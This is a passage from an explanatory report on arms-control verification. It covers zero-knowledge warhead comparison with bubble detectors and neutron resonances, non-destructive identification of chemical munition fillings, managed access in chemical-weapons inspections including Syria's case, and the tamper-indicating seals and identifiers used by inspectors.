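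An information barrier records secret data and then has to hide it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording any secret data. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge protocol lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

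Their 2012 paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair start with the same number of marbles, which she chooses at random. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each match, which makes it likely that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags held equal numbers. He cannot work out how many marbles were in each bag, because he does not know how many the last two buckets started with.

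For warheads, Glaser and his colleagues used bubbles in place of the marbles. The detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of liquid, heated past their normal boiling point. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so the neutron count accumulates over successive exposures, and the detector has no electronics for either side to tamper with.

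A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of these tubes. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each tube to neutrons beforehand. The agreed target for every tube is the count the beam would produce with nothing in its way, and the preload makes up the difference between that target and the count the reference warhead would produce in that position. If the inspected warhead matches the reference, every tube finishes at about the target.

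### One detector worked through

Suppose the target is 10,000 bubbles and the reference warhead would add 3,200 at one position. The host preloads the tube with about 6,800.

| Object in the beam | Preload | Object adds | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match | 6,800 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Object giving 10 per cent fewer counts | 6,800 | 2,880 | 9,680 | 98 |

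For a true match, the standard deviation is again the square root of the expected count, or 100. The total scatters that much only if the preload also varies randomly. If the host could put exactly 6,800 bubbles in the tube every time, only the 3,200 from the warhead would vary, and the totals would have a standard deviation of √3,200, or about 57. An inspector who saw enough totals could square that number to recover the warhead's count. A preload made with neutrons has its own variance of 6,800, which brings the total variance to 10,000 whatever the warhead contributes. Glaser and colleagues explicitly require this random variation in the preload in their 2013 paper.

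The fake falls 320 bubbles short, or 3.2 standard deviations. If inspectors accept any total within three standard deviations of the target, a test with one tube will reject a true match about once in 370 tests, but it will accept this fake about 42 per cent of the time. Adding tubes makes the test much stronger. If seven tubes all had the same shortfall, their average would be more than eight standard deviations below the target. An actual fake would probably produce too many bubbles in some places and too few in others, so inspectors would add up the squared differences instead of averaging the counts.

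The host could try to cheat by preloading a tube with 7,120 bubbles, which would bring the fake's total to exactly 10,000. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which tube goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the host prepares one honest tube and one dishonest one, the inspector has an even chance of swapping them. The reference would then give 10,320 and the fake 9,680, and both would look wrong.

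With n objects, including one real reference, the host's best strategy is to make all the others fake and prepare a matching preload for each. If β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch, the chance that the host escapes detection is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

With β at 10 per cent, this probability is 55 per cent for two objects and 19 per cent for ten. With two objects, five independent rounds reduce it to about 5 per cent. This is consistent with *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), which gives 95 per cent confidence for five rounds.

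### The Princeton experiment

The researchers first tried the method in computer simulations of a British test object, a set of rings that includes 7.75 kg of tungsten but no nuclear material. In one fake, they replaced the tungsten with lead. Counts from 60 to 65 tubes were enough to detect this fake more than 99 per cent of the time, with a target of 1,000 bubbles and thresholds that would wrongly flag 5 per cent of true matches.

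Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then tested the method with real neutrons. They arranged five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood to represent a warhead, and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. They ran each test ten times, at about four minutes per exposure, and added up the counts, so a comparison took about 40 minutes of beam time, not counting the preloads. The target for the combined count was 1,191 bubbles.

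The table gives the probability that a true match would differ from the target by at least as much as the object did.

| Object | Probability of such a difference by chance |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One extra steel cube | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube missing | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 1.3% |

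The true match appeared as a match, and three of the fakes were clearly different. The last fake would fail a test set to reject 5 per cent of true matches but pass one set to reject 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues suggest using a stricter criterion or repeating the test to detect differences this small.

The experiment was noisier than the ideal case because calibrating the tubes and measuring the reference to work out the preloads both added random error. The reference error could leak information, because its size depends on the reference's secret counts and inspectors who saw many true matches might be able to estimate it. The host can make this error as small as necessary by measuring the reference more times beforehand.

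The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It showed that the preloads and the comparison work, but a real warhead is much more complicated than a few metal cubes, and an owner who wanted to cheat could design a fake that looks similar from the angles inspectors use.

### When a comparison goes wrong

The host's secret is safe only if the bubble totals are uniform across the array. If the beam failed to switch on, the tube in the worked example would still hold 6,800 bubbles. An inspector could subtract that from 10,000 and learn that the reference gives 3,200. Repeating the subtraction for every tube would give the inspector the complete radiograph.

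This danger discourages an owner from cheating, since offering a fake risks exposing the design of the real weapon. But an honest owner faces it too. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, point out that placing the warhead slightly out of position would leave bright and dark edges in the results. Even if each error were too small to notice, inspectors could combine many measurements to build up a picture of the warhead. The inspectors would also want to see the system reject a known fake, and that demonstration could reveal part of the preload.

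The Sandia panel proposed shuffling the tubes before anyone counted the bubbles. One tube with a count far from the target is enough to fail an object, so the inspectors don't need to know where that tube was. The panel was not sure shuffling would hide everything, because the spread of the counts might still reveal information. A separate detector could confirm that the beam had delivered the right number of neutrons.

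The host could also look at the tubes first and withhold them if something had gone wrong, but then the inspectors might suspect it of hiding or altering a bad result. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the tubes before the host examines them in private, and leaving the film undeveloped. If the host then released the tubes, the inspectors could develop the film and check that the tubes had not changed.

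Warhead measurements are also harder to repeat than cryptographic challenges, which a computer can easily run many times. According to the Sandia panel, a warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and more than a few dozen per object would be impractical. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* quotes Glaser on a smaller uncertainty, which is whether anyone could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one. If inspectors could, they could count the preloaded bubbles separately and recover the secret.

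### Methods that respond to particular isotopes

A radiograph made with 14 MeV neutrons, the energy Princeton used, shows shape and density well but distinguishes isotopes less well, because neutrons of that energy split uranium-235 and uranium-238 about equally readily. Glaser and Goldston therefore propose a second measurement with neutrons of about 0.3 MeV and tubes that respond only to neutrons above 0.5 MeV. The beam itself would then produce no bubbles, so any bubbles would come from nuclei splitting inside the object. Their example is a plutonium ball 8 centimetres across in which the share of plutonium-239 falls from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent.

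Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have used much slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb strongly at particular energies. These absorption peaks, or resonances, are a signature of the material. In a 2019 experiment, Engel and Danagoulian compared objects by these signatures and showed that the method could detect differences in both isotopes and shape if inspectors measured the objects from several angles.

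To protect the secret, the host places a filter, whose composition the inspectors don't know, in the beam along with the object. The inspectors see only the combined effect. If the warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium and the filter 2 kg, they can infer only that the warhead contains no more than 6 kg. The same filter stays in place for the reference and the inspected warhead, so any difference between the two measurements must come from the objects. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter with 1 to 2 kg of weapon-grade plutonium would make the upper limits too loose to be useful to a spy.

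The method may also be fast. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, a simulation study of a hollow sphere of nuclear material, estimates that a measurement could take less than a second with existing kinds of pulsed neutron source. A measurement took 40 minutes in the Princeton experiment, but that figure comes from a laboratory test rather than a simulation. The simulated test examines only the nuclear core, so inspectors would need another method to check the rest of the weapon.

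MIT researchers have also worked on a gamma-ray version that uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which nuclei absorb gamma rays at energies specific to their isotope and then emit gamma rays of their own. The beam passes through the warhead and strikes a foil that the host has made with a secret composition, and detectors record what the foil emits. If the warhead is missing an isotope, more gamma rays at the energies that isotope absorbs reach the foil, and the isotope's signal from the foil is stronger.

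### Where the first warhead comes from

All these comparisons show only that two objects are alike. If the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass. The Sandia panel noted that all the objects a host had ever declared could match one another and still be no different from an empty container. It saw no alternative to using a reference warhead that inspectors had reason to believe was real.

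Glaser and colleagues propose that inspectors pick the reference warhead at random from those deployed on missiles. A state has a strong reason to keep real warheads there, because dummies would be useless in a war and would not deter anyone who found out about them. Princeton University's account of the project describes a variation in which inspectors compare a large set of warheads, including several they chose from deployed missiles. If all the objects match and at least one of those from the missiles is real, they are all real.

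This strongly discourages large-scale cheating. Suppose the inspectors choose five deployed warheads at random. If half of those on the missiles are dummies, the chance that all five are dummies is about 3 per cent. To raise that chance to even 50 per cent, the owner would need to put dummies in about 87 per cent of the places, giving up most of its deployed force to protect a hidden one.

The argument is weaker for warheads that are no longer deployed. Inspectors cannot take a retired type from a missile, and a reference of a newer type would not match it. For bombs that have been in storage for years, inspectors would have to rely on records and other evidence of where the weapons came from. They could also run an attribute test on the proposed reference, which would rule out an empty container or a lump of lead but not a dummy containing enough plutonium.

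An information barrier can store a template, but the Princeton method needs the reference warhead itself, or another that inspectors trust as much, for every new comparison. Inspectors therefore need an unbroken chain of custody for the reference warhead from the missile to the test site and between later inspections. The host also has to keep a live weapon available for years as a reference.

### Tracking warheads in 2025 and 2026

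Some recent work deals with warhead records instead of radiation. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system for tracking declared warheads without publishing where they are. The owner first hands over a cryptographic commitment, a string of digits that hides the details of the declaration but prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner can then supply a mathematical proof that the hidden entries comply with the treaty, for example by staying below a limit.

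The system combines hash functions, which turn data into such strings, so that neither side has to rely solely on a function the other chose. The prototype includes GOST, a Russian standard. The designers tested the prototype in a simulation and have not yet adapted it to agreements among several countries or to the systems that China and India use.

A record like this could help with the problem of the first warhead. An owner that had committed years earlier to the history of every weapon would find it harder to invent a convincing past for a dummy when inspectors asked for a reference warhead. But the proof can only show that the entries are consistent. It would be just as valid if the owner had registered a dummy as a warhead at the start, so inspectors would still have to measure some of the objects.

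Physicists are still working on the measurements, as in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), and governments have yet to decide what they would accept. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation used a tabletop exercise on verifying warheads to help officials think through that choice, according to its *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). Participants considered how negotiators weigh confidence in a measurement against its intrusiveness, much as the Trilateral Initiative's experts had done a quarter-century earlier.

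## Identifying the filling of chemical munitions while limiting what inspectors see

Inspectors looking for chemical weapons usually need to know what a munition contains, not how it works. The casing is a poor guide, because armies fill the same type of 155-millimetre artillery shell with explosive, smoke or nerve agent. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, American soldiers recovering shells after the First World War could identify the filling only from paint colours and stencilled markings, which could fade or corrode. A cheat could also repaint a shell.

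Drilling into a chemical shell is dangerous because the shell could leak and usually contains a burster, an explosive charge that breaks the casing open. Workers can take samples safely in a sealed chamber at a destruction plant, but inspectors can't do this for every shell in a depot, so they need instruments that can identify the filling through the steel.

A state that has declared a stock of sarin has no reason to hide that its shells contain sarin. Secrecy becomes a problem when inspectors search for undeclared chemical weapons at a site with other secrets, such as a nuclear weapons store or a pharmaceutical factory. Inspections there also need rules about what else the inspectors may see.

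### X-rays and sound

American teams X-ray a suspect munition before trying to identify its chemicals, according to the patent *PINS chemical identification software*. The image shows the burster, the fuze and the level of any liquid. If the operator tilts the shell and takes a second image, a liquid's surface stays horizontal, while a solid's tilts with the shell. An exposure takes seconds or minutes, and setting up takes longer. Water and sarin look much alike on an X-ray, and the tilt test doesn't work on a shell filled to the top because no surface is visible.

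Sound can also distinguish liquid fillings from solid ones. In acoustic resonance spectroscopy, an operator makes the casing vibrate over a range of frequencies and records those at which it resonates. A liquid changes the resonances differently from a solid because it can slide along the wall. Software compares the pattern with templates from shells whose contents are known.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, built one version for the UN inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and another for a US-Russian agreement on chemical weapons, according to *Acoustic Resonance Spectroscopy (ARS) Munition Classification System enhancements*. A laboratory in Idaho developed a version that reads the vibrations with a laser, without touching the shell. *Classification of munition fill using laser acoustics* reports that the laboratory's researchers used it on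 more than a hundred 155-millimetre munitions.

These instruments can show that a shell holds liquid, but not which liquid. Sinha, Anthony and Lizon, in *Swept Frequency Acoustic Interferometry Technique for Chemical Weapons Verification and Monitoring*, describe a method that goes further by sending sound through the liquid itself. The sound reflects between the inner walls and produces a peak whenever a whole number of half-wavelengths fits between them. If the walls are a distance L apart and neighbouring peaks are Δf apart in frequency, the speed of sound in the liquid is

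c = 2LΔf

If the walls are 12 centimetres apart and the peaks are 6,200 hertz apart, sound travels through the liquid at 1,488 metres a second, close to its speed in water. The instrument also measures how quickly the sound fades at different frequencies, which gives the liquid's density. According to *Applications of swept-frequency acoustic interferometer for nonintrusive detection and identification*, the measurement takes less than 20 seconds, and sound speed, attenuation and density together identify the agent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Chemical weapons sensor designed with COTS software* reports successful tests on many kinds of chemical munition at American depots, though the account comes largely from the developer.

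Temperature can cause errors in any of these acoustic methods. It changes the speed of sound, so inspectors have to allow for it when they compare a reading with a reference. Cold can also freeze a liquid filling. Mustard agent freezes at about 14°C, so inspectors who test for liquid on a cold morning could clear a mustard shell because its filling is solid.

### Reading elements with neutrons

Portable isotopic neutron spectroscopy (PINS) is the main American instrument for identifying a filling. It places a small neutron source, usually californium-252, beside the shell. The neutrons pass through the steel, and some strike nuclei in the filling. Whether a nucleus absorbs or deflects the neutron, it can release gamma rays at energies specific to its element. ORTEC, which makes the instrument, gives 2.2 million electronvolts (MeV) for hydrogen and 1.3 MeV for phosphorus. A germanium detector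 records the gamma rays, and a computer identifies the elements that produced them.

Explosives contain a lot of nitrogen, nerve agents contain phosphorus and mustard agent contains chlorine (Process Engineering, *Spectroscopy technique improves destruction of chemical weapons*). The table gives each element's percentage by weight, calculated from the chemical formulas.

| Filling | Phosphorus | Chlorine | Sulphur | Arsenic | Nitrogen | Hydrogen |
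|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin (nerve agent) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| VX (nerve agent) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Mustard (blister agent) | 0 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lewisite (blister agent) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| Phosgene (choking agent) | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White phosphorus (smoke) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TNT (explosive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |

Suppose a depot declares that a shell contains white phosphorus, which armies use to make smoke. The spectrum has a strong peak at 1.3 MeV, so the filling contains phosphorus, as declared. But the spectrum also has a peak at 2.2 MeV, much larger than the one inspectors get from a nearby patch of ground. The filling therefore contains hydrogen, and white phosphorus has none. The spectrum shows no sign of sulphur, which rules out VX. An X-ray shows a liquid, whereas white phosphorus is solid below 44°C. The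 shell probably holds a nerve agent like sarin.

Soman, another nerve agent, contains the same elements as sarin, so inspectors would have to tell them apart by the proportions. Sarin has 10 hydrogen atoms for each phosphorus atom and soman has 16. Difluor, an ingredient that some shells mix with alcohol in flight to make sarin, has three. Damp soil or plastic near the shell adds hydrogen to the reading, so a careless background measurement could lead inspectors to mistake one of these chemicals for another. That mistake hardly matters when they are checking a smoke shell, which should contain none of the three. Misidentification matters more with a drum in a chemical plant, because many ordinary pesticides also contain phosphorus and sulphur.

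Chlorine compounds cause similar trouble. The instrument's developers in Idaho have had difficulty separating phosgene from several tear gas fillings.

A PINS measurement typically takes 100 to 1,000 seconds, according to the fact sheet *portable isotopic neutron spectroscopy*. PINS is most sensitive to smoke fillings, then to agents containing chlorine, then to those containing phosphorus. It is least sensitive to explosives, because nitrogen interacts weakly with neutrons. This is a drawback for treaty inspections, because most shells in a compliant depot hold explosives and will take longest to confirm.

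At 1,000 seconds each, neutron checks of 41 shells (the sample needed in the earlier example of 200 containers) would take more than 11 hours with one instrument. Acoustic checks, at 20 seconds each, would take about 14 minutes, excluding setup. Inspectors can save time by screening many shells with sound and using neutrons only on those that seem to hold liquid, but this could miss shells in which the mustard agent has frozen.

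The californium source emits neutrons constantly, so inspectors must transport it in shielding and keep people away from it. In *A Comparison of Neutron-Based Non-Destructive Assessment Methods for Chemical Warfare Materiel*, the Idaho laboratory compared it with an electronic generator, which an operator can switch off.

Few error rates have been published for any of these methods. Some of the acoustic tests, including those in *Techniques for classifying acoustic resonant spectra*, used harmless substitutes, which may not behave like agent that has been thickening in a shell for 40 years. Small trials also can't establish a very low error rate. An instrument that misclassifies 3 per cent of shells has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right. In a depot of 10,000 shells, it would get about 300 wrong.

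### What the owner may hide

The rules for managed access are in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons in several ways:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put shrouds over displays, stores and equipment, including electronics
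- log off computers and turn off devices that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to the chemicals on the Convention's three lists, called schedules, and the substances they break down into
- ask the inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of areas inside a building, which is known as random selective access
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site

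A state that uses these rights to shroud an object, or to give less than full access to a room, container or vehicle, must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it is hiding has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The Annex suggests lifting all or part of a shroud, or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway, and allows other methods. If a tarpaulin covers secret radar equipment, for example, the state might uncover one end, or show that the object is too small to be a reactor for making nerve agent.

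The inspectors also have an obligation to start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and to use more intrusive ones only as they think necessary. START I left more of this choice to the escort. But the Convention's inspectors still have to negotiate access to each place, and they can't force their way in. They can record how much access and cooperation they received, and their report goes to the OPCW and its member states. A host that refuses everything therefore creates evidence against itself, though governments may disagree about how strong that evidence is.

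The restriction on sample analysis resembles an information barrier. The host can ask the team to look only for chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules, so that the analysis doesn't reveal the formula of a new drug or rocket fuel. However, the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including many that are not on the schedules. Chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns, has never been scheduled. The Novichok nerve agents were added only in 2020, two years after the attack in Salisbury, England. Before then, an analysis restricted to the schedules would not have flagged a sample of either, unless that sample also contained a scheduled chemical.

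Managed access also applies outside challenge inspections. When a state converts a former chemical weapons factory to peaceful use, inspectors can enter the converted facility freely for ten years and take samples from any part of it. On the rest of the plant site they have only managed access, according to the OPCW's text of the Convention.

### Practice inspections

Several countries tested these ideas on themselves before the Convention was complete. Britain held six practice challenge inspections at government sites. Cooper, who advised the British delegation at the treaty negotiations, describes in *Inspections on Request* (1990) how the early ones went wrong. Inspectors had to argue for every bit of access to a building, then found it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more.

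The British devised random selective access in response. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent of the visible bunkers to enter. Staff then masked sensitive features inside the chosen bunkers while the inspectors waited and checked people going in and out to make sure nobody removed anything. Some of the bunkers contained nuclear weapons, but the inspectors never learned how many weapons the whole site held.

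At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls. The inspectors could enter up to 20 per cent of them. Staff shrouded equipment in each zone, and the inspectors considered every shrouded object too small to contain anything relevant. The hosts subdivided the most secret zones and offered access to a percentage of the smaller areas. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team could not work out what the building was for.

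Cooper argues that the free choice of zones effectively ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building, but that depends on how much space they would have taken up. Inspectors who choose eight of 40 zones at random have a 92 per cent chance of entering at least one illegal zone if there are ten, 69 per cent if there are five, and 20 per cent if there is only one. The method is therefore much more likely to expose a production line than a cupboard full of samples.

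The inspectors had no portable instruments for examining munitions. Cooper thought these would have made it easy to show that the weapons in the bunkers were not chemical. They probably would have, but the hosts would have needed an information barrier to keep the warheads' isotopes secret.

West Germany tried a different approach in August 1989, at an air force ammunition depot with about 35 stores and service buildings. Five inspectors spent around six hours there, mostly away from the ammunition. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), they looked for signs that people on the site handled poison: protective clothing, decontamination equipment, special treatment of liquid waste, and stunted plants. They visited the medical station, the workshops and the scrapyard, and formed an unexpectedly clear view before they reached the ammunition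 area.

They then examined two ammunition stores. Some munitions were in sealed containers, which the inspectors left closed because opening them would have damaged the seals. The German report concludes that the surrounding evidence and simple sampling would rule out chemical agents in these munitions "with a high degree of probability". The inspectors' experts also explained how they could use X-rays or a stethoscope to check a munition for liquid.

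That confidence seems too high for a small hidden stock. If one of 35 buildings had held chemical shells in well-sealed crates, inspectors choosing two at random would have had about a 6 per cent chance of picking it. The inspectors relied on signs that come mostly from making, repairing or regularly handling chemical weapons, and a few pallets at the back of a bunker might produce none of them. The depot also knew about the visit a few days in advance and had no chemical weapons to hide. The trial is better evidence that an honest site can satisfy inspectors while keeping its secrets than that inspectors would catch a dishonest one.

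Commercial sites also took part in trials. In 1990 Canada reported on a trial inspection at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec, covering how the site used a stand-in for a controlled chemical and how the inspection affected confidential business information. East Germany reported on a trial at a chemical plant the same year.

By 2002 the British had concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, according to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. They had also found that when hosts were too helpful, inspectors began to feel steered. Tucker notes that trials up to then had used teams of about ten, while a large military or industrial site might need many more. A workshop he organised planned a hypothetical inspection with 30 inspectors, and the first obstacle was finding enough seats on commercial flights.

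### Syria, before and after Assad

The trials had willing hosts, but inspectors in Syria under Bashar al-Assad had a reluctant one. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. That month the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to immediate access to any site in the country. On paper, this was stronger than the access they would have had under a challenge inspection.

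Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped them abroad for destruction in 2014. But its declaration left out some facilities, materials and types of munition, as Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* describes. OPCW experts spent the next decade asking about the gaps, and the government kept changing its answers. From 2021, it stalled formal talks by refusing a visa to the team's lead expert. A rule like the INF Treaty's on two-year visas would have made that refusal harder.

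Syria also lost evidence it was holding. In 2021 it told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to the 2018 attack on Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders at a site about 60 kilometres away and had told Syria not to open or move them.

The OPCW's staff could do little about this alone. They cannot open an investigation into an alleged chemical attack on their own initiative (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025), so they depend on member states to act. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote.

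After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors into places they had been unable to enter. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Syria's representative put the number at more than 70, and also reported ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Syria's emergencies minister told the OPCW's annual conference in November that the country had given the organisation more than 100,000 pages of documents and arranged interviews with witnesses. The inspectors made these discoveries mainly because the new government wanted them to succeed, not because they had better instruments.

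In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs contained no agent. The Convention also bans unfilled munitions if they were specially designed to carry chemicals, so inspectors have to recognise an empty bomb by its design. Neutron and ultrasound methods examine the filling, so they would not have identified these bombs as chemical munitions.

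Member states restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Russia, Assad's former ally, still disputes the findings against his government. Its UN ambassador accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process to find "so-called concealed elements" of the old programme (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026).

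On 24 November the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference that work with Syria's new government had made significant progress in recent months. She said a team had found more equipment earlier that month, probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy* reports that Syria wants a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the special measures against it. When Defence24 reviewed the process after the August destruction, the OPCW still did not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, and 19 of the 26 issues its experts had raised since 2014 remained open.

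## Seals, identifiers and instruments both sides can trust

An inspection establishes what a container held while the inspectors were there. After they leave, the owner can open it, move it or replace it with one that looks the same. To rely on an earlier measurement, inspectors have to show that the container is the same one and that nobody has opened it since. Identifiers help with the first task, seals with the second and cameras with both. Together they maintain the chain of custody, an unbroken record that the container is still the one inspectors checked and is in the same state.

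### The life of a sealed container

IAEA inspectors have used the same basic metal seal since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes a copper and brass cap, about the size of a coin, that closes a loop of stranded wire. A container of nuclear material might go through these steps:

1. The inspectors measure the contents and write a reference record, with the container's number, its position and the result.
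2. They thread the wire through the lid's fastening and snap the cap onto its base, which joins the ends of the loop.
3. They record which seal is on which container. The inner faces of the cap and base have marks unique to that seal, which nobody can see while it is closed.
4. Months or years later, inspectors return and examine the container and the wire for damage.
5. They cut the wire and take the seal to Vienna, where IAEA staff check the marks against their records and look for signs of opening.
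6. If everything matches, the old measurement still stands and the inspectors don't have to repeat it.

Anyone with wire cutters can break the seal, but they would have to replace it with a seal that had the same hidden marks.

A seal can break by accident, for example when a forklift catches the wire, so a broken seal does not prove a violation. But inspectors can no longer rely on the old record, so they ask for an explanation and measure the contents again. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place. If one in 1,000 broke by accident each year, inspectors would have to remeasure about 23 containers.

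If the seal on a drum of uranium breaks, inspectors can measure the uranium again and regain most of the assurance they lost. A new measurement would not be enough for a reference warhead, which inspectors trust because it came from a deployed missile. If its seal broke, they would have to choose another warhead.

### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

In 2021, the IAEA checked over 17,000 metal and other passive seals, which have no electronics. Sending each metal seal to a laboratory in Vienna delays the result, so the inspectors have gone home by the time the laboratory finds a problem. In *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) cite faster results as one reason for designing a replacement that inspectors can check on site with a handheld reader.

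Inspectors could already check fibre-optic seals in the field. The COBRA seal closes a loop of cable containing many fine glass cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern unique to that seal. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they fit the seal and compare it with a second photograph when they return. The IAEA has used about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually alongside metal seals.

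An electronic seal monitors its loop continuously and records any opening. If it has a data connection, inspectors can read it from their office and look up the camera footage from the minute the seal was opened.

| Seal | How inspectors recognise it | Where they check it | When they can learn of an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Marks inside the cap and base | Vienna | After the next visit |
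| New passive seal | Pattern in the seal itself | On site | At the next visit |
| COBRA | Pattern of cut glass cores | On site | At the next visit |
| Electronic | Electronic identity | On site or remotely | Almost at once, if connected |

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new passive seal was gradually replacing the metal one. A new electronic model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four countries. "Asymmetric" refers to cryptography in which a device signs its messages with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message is genuine but cannot forge one.

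Sealing every container in a large store takes a lot of work. At five facilities in four countries, the IAEA instead installed laser curtains, which detect anything that enters a protected area. It also authorised software that picks out relevant images from surveillance cameras for use at seven facilities in Canada. The IAEA's newer cameras have housings that reveal tampering, and three layers of cryptography protect their images. A camera can show who approached a container, but it may also record activities that the owner wants to keep secret.

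### How well seals resist tampering

Specialists test a seal by trying to open and reclose it without leaving signs an inspector would notice. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested hundreds of seals this way and found that a practised person with ordinary tools could defeat nearly all of them, including expensive ones. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* describes an Oak Ridge design meant to correct a known vulnerability in some optical seals, though the article reads more like a laboratory announcement than an independent test.

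These findings are a poor guide to how often a cheat would succeed against a particular inspectorate. That depends on how carefully the inspectors check, and a laboratory examination can reveal damage that a quick look in a warehouse would miss. But a state that keeps sealed containers in its own building can have years to work on them, and its engineers have had more than half a century to study the metal seal's design. Inspectors can reduce both advantages by regularly replacing seals and by changing designs.

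The number of containers an owner must open to cheat also matters. Suppose the owner has an even chance of opening and resealing each one undetected. If inspectors check every seal, the chance of getting away with opening ten is about one in 1,000. But as with shielding, a method that works once may work on all ten. Using two different kinds of seal, as the IAEA does with COBRA and metal seals, makes that less likely.

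### Seals that nobody can check

The IAEA lost access to Isfahan, a nuclear site in Iran, when Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear facilities in June 2025. It believed that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was stored there. In April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had been unable to confirm that the uranium or the seals were still in place, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief*. Satellite images showed the site but not the seals on containers inside it.

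The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that, without declarations and access to verify them, it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. It still could not reach that conclusion in a report of 13 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but could not enter other facilities.

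If the inspectors return to Isfahan and find intact seals that pass examination, they will have good evidence that those containers stayed closed. Broken seals will be harder to interpret, because bombs could have damaged them. The inspectors would then need to find and measure the uranium, and any shortfall might be uranium that Iran had removed or that was still under the rubble.

Since North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne traces of radioactive gas and seismic data, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains. These can reveal a nuclear test or a running reactor, but none of them can establish what is in a particular container.

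### Numbers on missiles and marks in surfaces

A seal is useful only if inspectors can tell which container it belongs to. New START gave each long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier that the owner could never change. Inspectors already had the right under START I to read such identifiers on missiles for mobile launchers, and New START extended the system to missiles in silos and submarines.

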